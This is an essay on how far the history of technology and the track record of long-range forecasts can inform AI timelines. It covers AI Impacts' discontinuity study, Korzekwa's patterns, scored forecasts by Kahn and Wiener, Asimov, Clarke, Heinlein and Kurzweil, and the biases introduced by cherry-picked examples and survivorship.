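AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, is probably the best-known breakthrough in recent AI. It mislabelled 16.4 percent of the images, while every team in 2010 and 2011 had mislabelled at least a quarter. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of the trend on the raw error rate, four years ahead on the logarithm of the error rate, and six on the reciprocal. The reciprocal may suit the data better because reducing the error rate from 2 percent to 1 is harder than reducing it from 50 percent to 49. The trend covers only two years, so all three figures are weak evidence either way. Chess programs have a longer record, and their ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out.

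These AI results are less reassuring than they look, because measuring jumps in years of progress makes it very hard for a fast-moving field to show one. A measure that doubles every year would have to grow by a factor of about 10^30 at once to jump a century ahead. In a discussion of Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one commenter imagined a secret AI project with 10,000 times the budget of any known one. At the rate AI computing was then growing, the project would have been slightly under four years ahead. AI Impacts would not have counted that lead as a jump at all, though the project could have changed the world within months.

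A great advance such as penicillin can leave no jump in the trend. AI Impacts found that syphilis deaths in the United States fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", already worked about as well in patients who took it. Penicillin was much less unpleasant to take, so more patients presumably completed their treatment, but nobody has good figures on that. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which many historians credit with transforming the American South, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of a noisy trend in cotton cleaned per worker. Cotton production grew just as fast before Whitney's machine as after it.

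### What base rate the list can support

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) contained at least one large, robust jump. This figure is probably too high to use as a base rate for AI, because the researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. Suppose that only 5 in 100 technologies contain a large jump, and that people are ten times as likely to suggest those as any other. For every 50 suggestions with a jump there would then be 95 without, so 34 percent of the suggestions would have one. With selection this strong, one would expect a result like the group's even if large jumps were fairly rare.

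Grace also gives a rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year for these jumps. This figure averages over records that in some cases go back thousands of years, while most of the jumps came after 1800, perhaps because modern data is better.

The list is better evidence on where jumps happen. AI Impacts sorted its measures by how closely they matched a product's purpose. Sixteen measured features that are useful but not the main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these had 73 of the 88 jumps. Six measured roughly what a product was for, such as cotton cleaned per worker, and these had two jumps, neither of them large. People probably search harder for small improvements in the things they care about most, which would make progress there smoother. Six trends are only weak evidence, but they suggest that the economic value of AI will rise more smoothly than its score on any particular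 test.

To estimate a base rate, Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that had not been compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each and judged that 19 had seen a sudden jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the jumps big, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps. That gives 4 in 50, which he rounded to 10 percent.

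A member of the AI Impacts team compared the lists and found eight technologies on both. Sempere had rated seven of those as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of the seven, or about 42 percent. The team member thought this suggested that 32 percent was too low for strong candidates, but added that the rate for technologies in general could be much lower, because a broad category such as robotics may contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere replied that with so few cases, three out of eight suggested his guess of a third was roughly right. The estimate still depends on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles. For AI, Sempere raised the figure to about 30 percent, partly because of the language model GPT-3, and said he had not done so in a principled way.

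### Korzekwa's four patterns

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the search with Grace, proposes four patterns in how major technologies arrive. He estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

The first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and Alcock and Brown's aeroplane crash-landed in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin made too little to save the first patient. Inventors trying to be the first to reach a milestone give up everything it does not require. Korzekwa's clearest exception is the atomic bomb, which worked as a weapon from the start because its builders had scarce materials, little time and a need for secrecy.

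Progress often speeds up after a jump. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented in 1960. Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Computer hardware is an exception, since it improved at a very steady pace through several changes of underlying technology. Steam is another, because more than half a century passed between Newcomen's engine and Watt's separate condenser.

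Lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the famous one, often after a long period of stagnation. Almost twenty years before the laser, explosions in argon gas produced flashes far brighter than any earlier lamp. Steamships had been shortening Atlantic crossings for decades before the first transatlantic telegraph message and flight. Korzekwa finds this pattern less striking than the others because technology as a whole was accelerating between 1700 and 1950, so almost any invention of that period would have followed unusually fast progress.

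Experts can disagree about whether an invention will work until someone builds it. The telegraph's engineers disputed how signals travel along a very long cable, some of the atomic bomb's designers expected it to fail, and few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. If experts disagree this much just before an invention succeeds, then today's disagreement over whether current AI designs can reach human level is weak evidence that human-level AI is far off. It is equally weak evidence that human-level AI is close, because experts also disagree about inventions that never work.

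If AI follows these patterns, new capabilities will first appear in systems that are not much use, and valuable or dangerous versions will follow quickly. Korzekwa adds that a government spending billions might skip the useless stage, as the Manhattan Project did. The patterns can't be used to predict when the first version will appear, so in an AI timeline they mainly help estimate the time between a capability's first appearance and its first serious use.

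### Disputes over the sample and the measure

One reader objected that Korzekwa drew his cases from a search for sudden jumps, and so mostly left out technologies that improved gradually, such as computers, guns and mobile phones. Korzekwa basically agreed, noting that his examples all have an identifiable first version, while transformative AI may never have one. But he pointed out that some of his cases, including penicillin, had turned out not to be jumps.

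The same reader suggested that AI might be more like large ships and buildings than like lasers, because it could advance mostly by scaling up what already exists. Korzekwa replied that building height had hardly followed the underlying technology, so his patterns might well fail if AI resembled building height. He doubted that AI would, because powerful AI is worth far more than a tall building and people have more reason to build it as soon as they can. But he conceded that penicillin was also valuable and went unused for a decade.

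A harsher critic argued that the exercise proves nothing, because anyone free to choose the technology, the period and the measure can make progress look smooth or sudden. Even if AI took over the world in a week, a later historian could draw a curve on which each version was only slightly better than the last. The critic preferred to reason from physics, since people could have estimated the power of an atomic bomb from the masses of uranium and its fission products, but not from a graph of earlier explosives.

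Korzekwa answered that he was describing what usually happens, not stating a law. The bomb was an exception because nobody would have built a crude one just to learn from it, when the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium. The laser had at least as great a physical advantage over earlier lamps, but trying out a laser was cheap, and the first one was of little use. We can test his explanation on AI by asking how much each attempt costs. Training a leading model is expensive, which favours getting it right the first time, but researchers can try most ideas on small models beforehand.

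The critic is right that a smooth curve drawn afterwards is of little use to a forecaster. Physics would not have been enough either. Physicists in the 1930s had good measurements of nuclear masses, which showed how much energy splitting a nucleus would release but not when anyone would do it, and they still did not expect a nucleus to split.

The choice of measure is less arbitrary if the forecaster makes it in advance and for a reason. AI Impacts chose many of its measures because they seemed likely to contain a jump, which biases its collection towards sudden changes, the opposite of what the critic complains about. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, another commenter proposed asking whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships may have improved steadily for their builders, but they were sudden for the Aztecs, who had seen none of the earlier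 versions.

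## Long-range forecasts that were later scored

Another way to avoid relying on famous cases is to score old predictions instead of old technologies. A reviewer counts how many of the forecasts that have come due were right, including the forgotten ones. Reviewers of several collections of general technology forecasts have reported accuracy rates from 3 to 76 percent. The forecasters differed in skill, but much of that gap comes from how each reviewer picked forecasts and defined success.

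### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

The best-known list of this kind comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They listed 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". The book drew on five years of studies of the future at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that Kahn co-founded after making his name as a nuclear war strategist at the RAND Corporation.

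For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts from industry and universities rate each of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts after the century ended. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 something that might still happen, 4 a wrong prediction, and 5 a prediction that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent met that standard.

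That test is stricter than it looks. If seven judges gave an item a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the item failed, although nearly everyone thought it had come true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that averaging such ratings is technically improper but guesses that it made little difference to the overall picture. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the exercise for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could rely on long-range forecasts when making grants. He lists the four forecasts with the best ratings and the four with the worst:

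| Best rated | Worst rated |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
| Direct broadcasts from satellites to homes | Cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many uses for lasers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

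All four of the best-rated forecasts extended something that already worked in 1967, though that alone did not make a forecast succeed. American engineers had blasted a test crater with a nuclear explosive in 1962, but fallout, cost and public opposition ended their programme in the 1970s.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a separate summary of the review, lists them, including defence, materials, aerospace, health and lifestyle. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to the fact that computing power was already rising and its cost already falling in 1967. Cheaper parts let more people experiment and learn, and their work kept the trend going.

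Eighty percent is the best result among nine fields, so luck could have contributed to it. If each field had eleven items and every item had a 45 percent chance of success, at least one field would get nine or more right about one time in eight. But two later collections found the same advantage for information technology, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

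Whether 45 percent is a poor result depends on how many items Kahn and Wiener expected to come true. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 items to happen, in which case they were far too confident. By comparison, in studies using general-knowledge questions, ordinary people who say they are 90 percent sure of an answer are typically right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

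He rejects a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener agreed that 90 to 95 of the items had a "great likelihood" and meant by that a probability between 65 and 90 percent. His reason is a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely but important possibilities", which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range runs from odds of one to five, or about 17 percent, to odds of five to one, or about 83 percent. If they thought every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the second, they must have given each of the 100 a probability above 83 percent.

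The two authors were writing loosely, and that last step may read them too precisely. They could have thought the second list less likely overall while giving some items on the main list 70 percent. They also said that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. But the conclusion holds even if they gave the main list an average of 70 percent, because they would then have expected about 70 successes, and the judges found about 45.

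The second list included "true" artificial intelligence, which did not arrive by 2000. Kahn and Wiener's successful forecasts about computers concerned wider and cheaper use of a machine that businesses already owned.

### Larger collections and looser tests

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used about 300 forecasts that a consulting firm had assessed for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Of forecasts reaching up to ten years ahead, 38 to 39 percent succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer ones. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year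 Horizon*, report these figures and add that the 2013 study had dropped forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers.

Muehlhauser commissioned the same firm to study longer forecasts and subjects other than technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) examined 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, among them *The Year 2000* and *Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 warning about overuse of resources. The researchers could establish the outcomes of only 435 forecasts, and used 423 in the analysis. Every forecasting method did better than an uninformed guess, and forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion. Forecasts about the economy did worst.

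Unlike the earlier study, this one found that longer forecasts were no less accurate. The two results are compatible, because Mullins compared ten-year forecasts with longer ones and included none of the short forecasts that were most accurate in the earlier study. The 30 percent rule also allows larger errors in longer forecasts. For example, a 1972 forecast in the collection predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005, but the forecast counted as a success because the rule allows a 28-year forecast to be off by more than eight years in either direction.

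Both studies found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. This does not rule out a bias towards optimism, because the error can be measured only for events that have happened. Mullins's average therefore excludes the most over-optimistic forecasts, those of things that never happened, such as human hibernation. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post that offers impressions from wide reading, concludes that futurists were often too optimistic about dates, though far better than educated opinion at judging what would be technically feasible.

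Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, including a war novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists rated the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with four to ten of them rating each. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the overall accuracy as 76 percent. Forecasts about information technologies were much more accurate than those about weapons and vehicles that work by physical effect.

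Much of the gap between 14 percent and 76 percent comes from how success was defined. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as achieved if, by 2020, anyone in any advanced country had a fully tested system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. Suppose a writer in 1995 forecast a laser-guided tank shell for 2020 and an army had one by 2005. Kott and Perconti would give that forecast full marks. It would fail under the 30 percent rule, because the shell came 15 years early and the rule allows seven and a half. The stricter rule is the relevant one for anyone who needs to know when a technology will arrive.

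They also deliberately left diffusion out of their test. They wanted to judge the technology rather than the politics, and armies often field a weapon only when a war makes it necessary. They excluded forecasts too vague to assess, and when a writer said that something might be available if research went well, they scored it as a prediction that it would be. The result is good evidence that knowledgeable people can list devices that will exist in 25 years, but it doesn't show how sure those people were.

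Kott and Perconti describe two smaller studies. In 1981, researchers set out 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty, but it is a weak baseline because scenarios that sound unlikely usually don't happen. The other study, one of the few that tested diffusion, checked forecasts of when a technology would reach 30 percent adoption in industrial countries. It found average errors of one to three years at a ten-year horizon.

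### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Karnofsky, who had defined transformative AI in 2016, asked the forecasting consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to test people who were not famous for having been right, and he picked these three because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and owe their fame to their stories. Arb excluded the fiction and searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, for predictions about technology and its effects. It then paid contractors to help mark each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous.

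Karnofsky calculated the success rates without the ambiguous cases. Counting them as failures lowers every figure, and lowers Asimov's most:

| Writer and type of prediction | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate if ambiguous cases fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Asimov, technology only | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
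| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Clarke, technology only | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Heinlein, technology only | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and calls their combined record mediocre but not hopeless.

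Karnofsky notes that people who made casual guesses got 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right, as Kahn and Wiener did. Forecasts of transformative AI have involved far more work, so he thinks they deserve more trust. Even if they are only as good as Asimov's, he argues, they deserve attention because they are important and have a fair chance of being right. He does not dispute that past forecasters were overconfident, but he thinks overconfident forecasts can still be useful.

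The record provides little evidence about timing, which matters most for an AI timeline. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned each of these the average horizon of its author's dated predictions. Only 25 predictions were about technology, rated difficult and tied to a definite date. Of those, 11 were right, seven were wrong and seven were ambiguous.

The difficulty ratings are also doubtful. Arb's scorers guessed, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. Harder predictions should come true less often, and Heinlein's did, with one right and 16 wrong. But Asimov's success rate was slightly higher on difficult predictions (48 percent) than on all his predictions, and Clarke's was clearly higher (58 percent). The scorers knew the outcomes, which may have made the predictions that came true look bolder to them.

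One reader suggested that only writers with a fairly good sense of the future could have lasted long enough to become the Big Three, since stories that misjudge the future come to look silly. Another disputed individual scores, including the one for Heinlein's 1949 prediction that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this right, apparently because of autopilots and an airborne military command post, but changed it to ambiguous after the reader, who thought it was clearly wrong, complained.

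In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting group Sage roughly measured how much such scores depend on the scorer. He asked two OpenAI language models to find and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov, as Arb had done. The older model found between 6 and 17 predictions across runs, and the newer one between 12 and 17. In a typical run, ten predictions matched Arb's, and seven of those ten received the same score. Where the scores differed, the models were generally harsher. The test covers only one article, and current models might agree with Arb more often. Still, if three scores in ten can change with the scorer, a difference of a few percentage points between two forecasters means very little.

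### A harsher review of futurists

In the same year as Karnofsky's essay, a software engineer published a much less favourable review of futurists' predictions. The engineer started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and marked a prediction right only if it was true as written. Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right, or 7 percent. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent in the half of a 1997 book that the engineer checked, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10 percent. Several others' predictions were too vague to score. An associate of Kurzweil's had cited the same list as evidence that Kurzweil was right 86 percent of the time.

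The engineer blames the failures mostly on shallow knowledge of the subject and on faith in one big idea, usually exponential growth. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually. The actual annual gain in 2001 was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Dixon correctly saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many by 2005.

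For contrast, the engineer looked at people who knew their subject well. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about the software industry, most of them for the next five to ten years, and got about half right. The engineer considers 1990s memos by Microsoft executives uncannily accurate about the internet's future, but they contained few dated claims that could be scored. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against people who expected dramatic change. The engineer chose these examples from memory, already knowing they had done well, and admits that this could bias the comparison.

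Karnofsky and the engineer disagree about Kurzweil's record. In 2020, volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from true to false. Karnofsky reports that 52 percent were false, and that false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. He still thinks the record across both of Kurzweil's sets of predictions is between mediocre and fine. The engineer objects that these figures count individual votes, although each volunteer chose which predictions to rate. Averaging the votes for each prediction first leaves only 3 of the 105 rated true.

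The objection about votes is sound, but averaging also distorts the results by pulling scores towards the middle. A prediction counts as true only if almost every volunteer said it was. By the same method, only 32 of the 105 predictions count as false, which is 30 percent rather than 52 percent. A fair summary is that the volunteers thought few of the predictions were clearly right and many more were wrong.

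Apart from the arithmetic, the two reviewers use different rules. Arb counted some statements that the engineer would not call predictions, such as questions about whether computers might spoil professional sport. Karnofsky leaves out near misses, while the engineer counts them as wrong. The engineer concedes that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein still do much better than the Wikipedia futurists under strict scoring.

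Karnofsky and the engineer also want different things from a forecast. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can say something non-obvious about the distant future with a reasonable chance of being right, and a 40 percent success rate is enough for that. That rate is poor for the engineer, who wants to know whose statements a person could safely rely on. The engineer's doubt matters more when the old record is used to judge present forecasts of AI. Hours of work and stated probabilities help only if the forecaster understands what drives the result. If one uncertain input decides a model's answer, the model is no more reliable than that input, however carefully it was built.

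### What the accurate forecasts had in common

Of the factors linked to a forecast's accuracy, its field has the best support. Albright found that forecasts about computers and communication were more accurate than others, and Kott and Perconti found the same for information technology in forecasts made thirty years later by different people. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, and said that nothing else in their data explained the difference. But all three collections cover the late twentieth century and the years just after, when chips were improving at an unusually steady rate. A forecaster who expects forecasts about AI to do as well is assuming that AI will progress as regularly.

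The evidence for following a steady, measured trend is a little weaker. Albright proposed it as an explanation after seeing the results. Mullins offers better support, since forecasts from trends beat expert opinion across several subjects. Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. But Mullins could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate. The engineer's futurists also believed they were following trends, but some started from a wrong rate, as Kurzweil did with life expectancy, and others extended a curve that was about to flatten, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1958.

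Knowing the subject plausibly helps forecasters succeed, but there is little evidence that it does. Most of that evidence comes from a few examples the engineer hand-picked, and the people in them usually predicted less than ten years ahead. Rutherford and Fermi knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive, yet neither foresaw the chain reaction before fission was discovered.

Precise wording helps people agree on whether a forecast came true, but it does not seem to make the forecast more likely to be right. Albright's judges agreed most about plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about items like new techniques for keeping physically fit. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often.

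### Why Muehlhauser thinks the records teach little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a large, varied set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead that would show how accurate such forecasts tend to be. He concluded that the existing studies, including one he had commissioned, were hard to learn from.

Vague wording is the most common problem. One 1964 forecast was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether that would include a program that could only do well on intelligence tests, or one that beat people at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, so whether the forecast was right depends on the answer. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist by 1991, and the early internet might qualify if a few thousand users count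 as wide access.

Even a forecast with numbers can be ambiguous. Muehlhauser cites as adequately precise a 1977 forecast that the average American car would get 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. In 2000, new cars averaged about 28 and all cars on the road about 22, so the forecast was right only if it meant new cars. Other forecasts are clearly worded but lack reliable data to score them against. For a forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the researchers found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

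Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were well calibrated. Words such as "likely" are too vague to replace them, as Fermi's "remote possibility" showed. Muehlhauser would not have had to argue at length about what Kahn and Wiener meant by "90-95 per cent" if they had written a number beside each item.

The lack of a baseline is more serious, because nobody can repair it afterwards. Anyone can score well by predicting easy things, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Judging whether 45 percent was a good result requires knowing how a simple method would have done on the same 100 items. In 1967 someone could have polled educated people on the list, or extended existing trends where there were figures, but nobody did. Fye and colleagues and Mullins compared their forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser does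 not find those comparisons convincing. Random guessing requires a fixed set of possible answers, which a forecast like "human hibernation by 2000" lacks.

Muehlhauser also complains that forecasters had little reason to be accurate, since nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises seems to have checked the results. He adds that few studies were designed to show why some forecasts did better than others. When forecasts based on trends beat expert opinion, for instance, it may be because people use trends for easier questions. A randomised experiment, in which forecasters use an assigned method on the same questions, would show whether the method itself made the difference, but the results would take at least ten years.

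Muehlhauser's last complaint is that the old forecasts may not resemble the ones people need now. His example is the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which avoids most of the other problems. Tetlock asked experts precise questions about politics and economics up to 25 years ahead, such as whether a given country would deploy a nuclear weapon. The possible answers covered every outcome, so he could compare the experts with random choice. Critics of forecasting often cite his finding that accuracy fell towards chance within about five years. Muehlhauser found that the fall was smaller than he had assumed, and that when Tetlock published in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

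Tetlock's later tournaments mostly used questions that closed within six months. *How feasible is long range forecasting* quotes a note that compares the accuracy of the best participants about 375 days and about 125 days before a question closed. According to the note, those results are at least compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but applying them to forecasts decades ahead would mean extrapolating from about one year of data.

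In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for some of the longer forecasts, including 25-year ones. They had chosen subjects that change slowly, to give the experts a fair chance. Specialists were better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. So expertise can improve forecasts made decades ahead on some questions.

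These questions had precedents, since countries had acquired nuclear weapons and borders had moved before. Muehlhauser points out that some of his foundation's forecasts concern events that have never happened, and that he had no comparable record to consult for those. The arrival of transformative AI is such an event.

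## How choosing memorable cases distorts a forecast

Most arguments about long-range forecasting don't use scored records of past forecasts. Muehlhauser found that people who think it can be done list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. Arguments about AI timelines often rely on selected examples too, with one side citing the bomb and the aeroplane and the other citing the steam engine and the electric motor. Even if all these stories were accurate, the way people chose them would limit what a forecaster could learn from them.

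### Four failures in a thousand forecasts

Michael Aird considered how Ord and Yudkowsky came to choose their four cases: Rutherford on atomic energy, Fermi on the chain reaction, the bomb more broadly, and Wilbur Wright on flight. For the sake of argument, he supposed that all four were clear failures by real experts. He guessed that Ord and Yudkowsky had gone looking for failures, remembered some from earlier searches, or known many old forecasts and mentioned the ones that suited their point. If so, Aird argued, they would have found their four cases almost as easily in a world where experts are right 99 percent of the time as in one where experts are right 1 percent of the time.

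As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 expert forecasts survive in print and that each had the same chance of failing badly. One person reads them all to find four failures to publish. Another picks four without reading any.

| Chance that any one forecast failed badly | Chance that the searcher finds at least four failures | Chance that four forecasts picked blindly all failed |
|---|---|---|
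| 0.01% | about 4 in a million | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1 in a trillion |
| 1% | 99% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | almost 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 1 in 16 |

Someone searching 1,000 forecasts for four failures will have about ten to choose from if 1 percent failed, and about 500 if half failed. They will almost certainly find four in either case, so the likelihood ratio between the two failure rates is only about 1.01, and seeing the four failures should hardly change a reader's mind about which rate is true. If four forecasts were instead drawn at random and all had failed, they would favour the 50 percent rate over the 1 percent rate by about six million to one.

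Suppose an AI researcher says confidently that human-level AI will not arrive within twenty years. If confident denials like this turn out wrong 1 percent of the time, a listener with no other information should put the chance of its arriving by then at about 1 percent, and if they turn out wrong half the time, at 50 percent. The four stories are consistent with both rates, so the listener can't use them to choose between the two estimates.

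Authors rarely say how hard it was to find their cases, though this would be informative. Aird noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all used the same few cases, and suggested that this might be weak evidence that clear failures are hard to find. This is reasonable in principle, because two people who each picked four cases at random from a pool of ten would have 1.6 in common on average, while two people picking four from a pool of 500 would almost never share one. But the three authors very probably read each other or a common source, as Aird also thought, and if so, the overlap is little evidence of the pool's size.

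### What a few cases can still establish

Aird allowed that hand-picked cases have some value, and some of his readers argued that they have more. The simplest reply is that one counterexample refutes a universal claim. If a single leading scientist has called something impossible and it then happened, such statements don't settle the matter. Aird agreed, and noted that in places Ord and Yudkowsky claim no more than this. That is enough for some decisions. For example, a government choosing whether to fund any research on AI safety might only need to know that experts' denials can be wrong.

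A few cases can also correct a starting view that is badly wrong. Suppose someone thinks that only one expert forecast in 10,000 fails badly. As the table shows, a search through 1,000 forecasts would then have about four chances in a million of finding four failures. Finding them therefore favours a 1 percent failure rate over the starting view by about 260,000 to one. Aird also conceded this, adding that "experts are almost certainly right" may be many people's unspoken assumption. So the stories can move a reader from blind trust to accepting a failure rate of around 1 percent or more, but they can't show whether the rate is 1 percent or 50.

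Another reader appealed to Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*, which recommends very small samples. Someone who has no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a lot by weighing one taken at random from the packet. If someone had picked out the heaviest one, weighing it would give little more than an upper limit. Aird replied that he worried less about the sample's size than about whether it was representative.

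Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts search for sudden jumps and later led the AI Futures Project, made the best reply. He argued that even cherry-picked examples are informative if they come from a small enough set. Suppose there have been only 100 important technological advances, and that nuclear weapons and the aeroplane are two of them. Then at least 2 percent of important advances caught almost the whole world by surprise, regardless of how the two examples came to mind. If both belong in the top 20, then at least 10 percent of those 20 did. Aird accepted that this is closer to what he, Ord and Yudkowsky care about, since transformative AI would clearly be an important technology.

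Kokotajlo's argument sets a minimum for the rate but no maximum, because nobody has looked at the other 98 advances. It also requires someone to draw up the list of 100 without considering how surprising each advance was, and he admitted that he had no principled way of judging importance. People may remember an invention as important partly because it shocked them. The aeroplane may not have surprised "almost the whole world", since the people building aeroplanes expected one to fly and H. G. Wells had publicly forecast it. The remedy is to settle the list first, then find out what informed people were saying about each item ten years before it worked. Kokotajlo suggested starting with the AI Impacts jumps, which his colleagues had chosen because they broke a trend. That selection is also biased, but it depends less on whether an expert had said something embarrassing.

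### Technologies that never arrived

People rarely tell stories about machines that nobody managed to build, so anyone who estimates waiting times from famous inventions leaves out the technologies that never arrived. This selection effect is called survivorship bias.

Forecasters who use nuclear energy as an example nearly always choose fission and leave out fusion. Rutherford's laboratory fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen in 1934, four years before Hahn and Strassmann split uranium. A fission reactor was working within four years of their discovery, but no fusion power station has yet sold electricity. In 1955, at a United Nations conference, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades.

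Molecular nanotechnology is a more recent example. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, and warned that self-copying machines might consume the living world. Many people took this "grey goo" danger very seriously in the 1990s and early 2000s. Yudkowsky, at about twenty, expected the technology by 2010. By the end of the 2000s Drexler's programme had faded, and nobody has built such a machine. It would be unfair to judge Yudkowsky's later arguments by something he wrote at that age, but any record of how dramatic forecasts turn out should include this episode as well as Szilard's correct forecast.

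Leaving out technologies that have not arrived can make a quick arrival look more likely than it is. Suppose engineers began work on ten technologies fifty years ago. Five arrived, after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years, and five have still not arrived. Three of the five successes came within twenty years, which suggests a 60 percent chance of arrival in that time. Counting all ten technologies lowers the estimate to 30 percent. The missing five may still arrive, but a forecaster should treat their fifty years without success as evidence about waiting times.

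Kahneman and Lovallo's story of a school curriculum, which Green and Armstrong retell in the forecasting study described below, shows how far a forecast can differ from the record of similar cases. Daniel Kahneman was working with a small team on a new course in decision-making for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long it would take to prepare a proposal for the education ministry, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced member to recall similar projects. The man said that about 40 percent of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He had just given a far more optimistic estimate himself, and the project ended up taking eight years.

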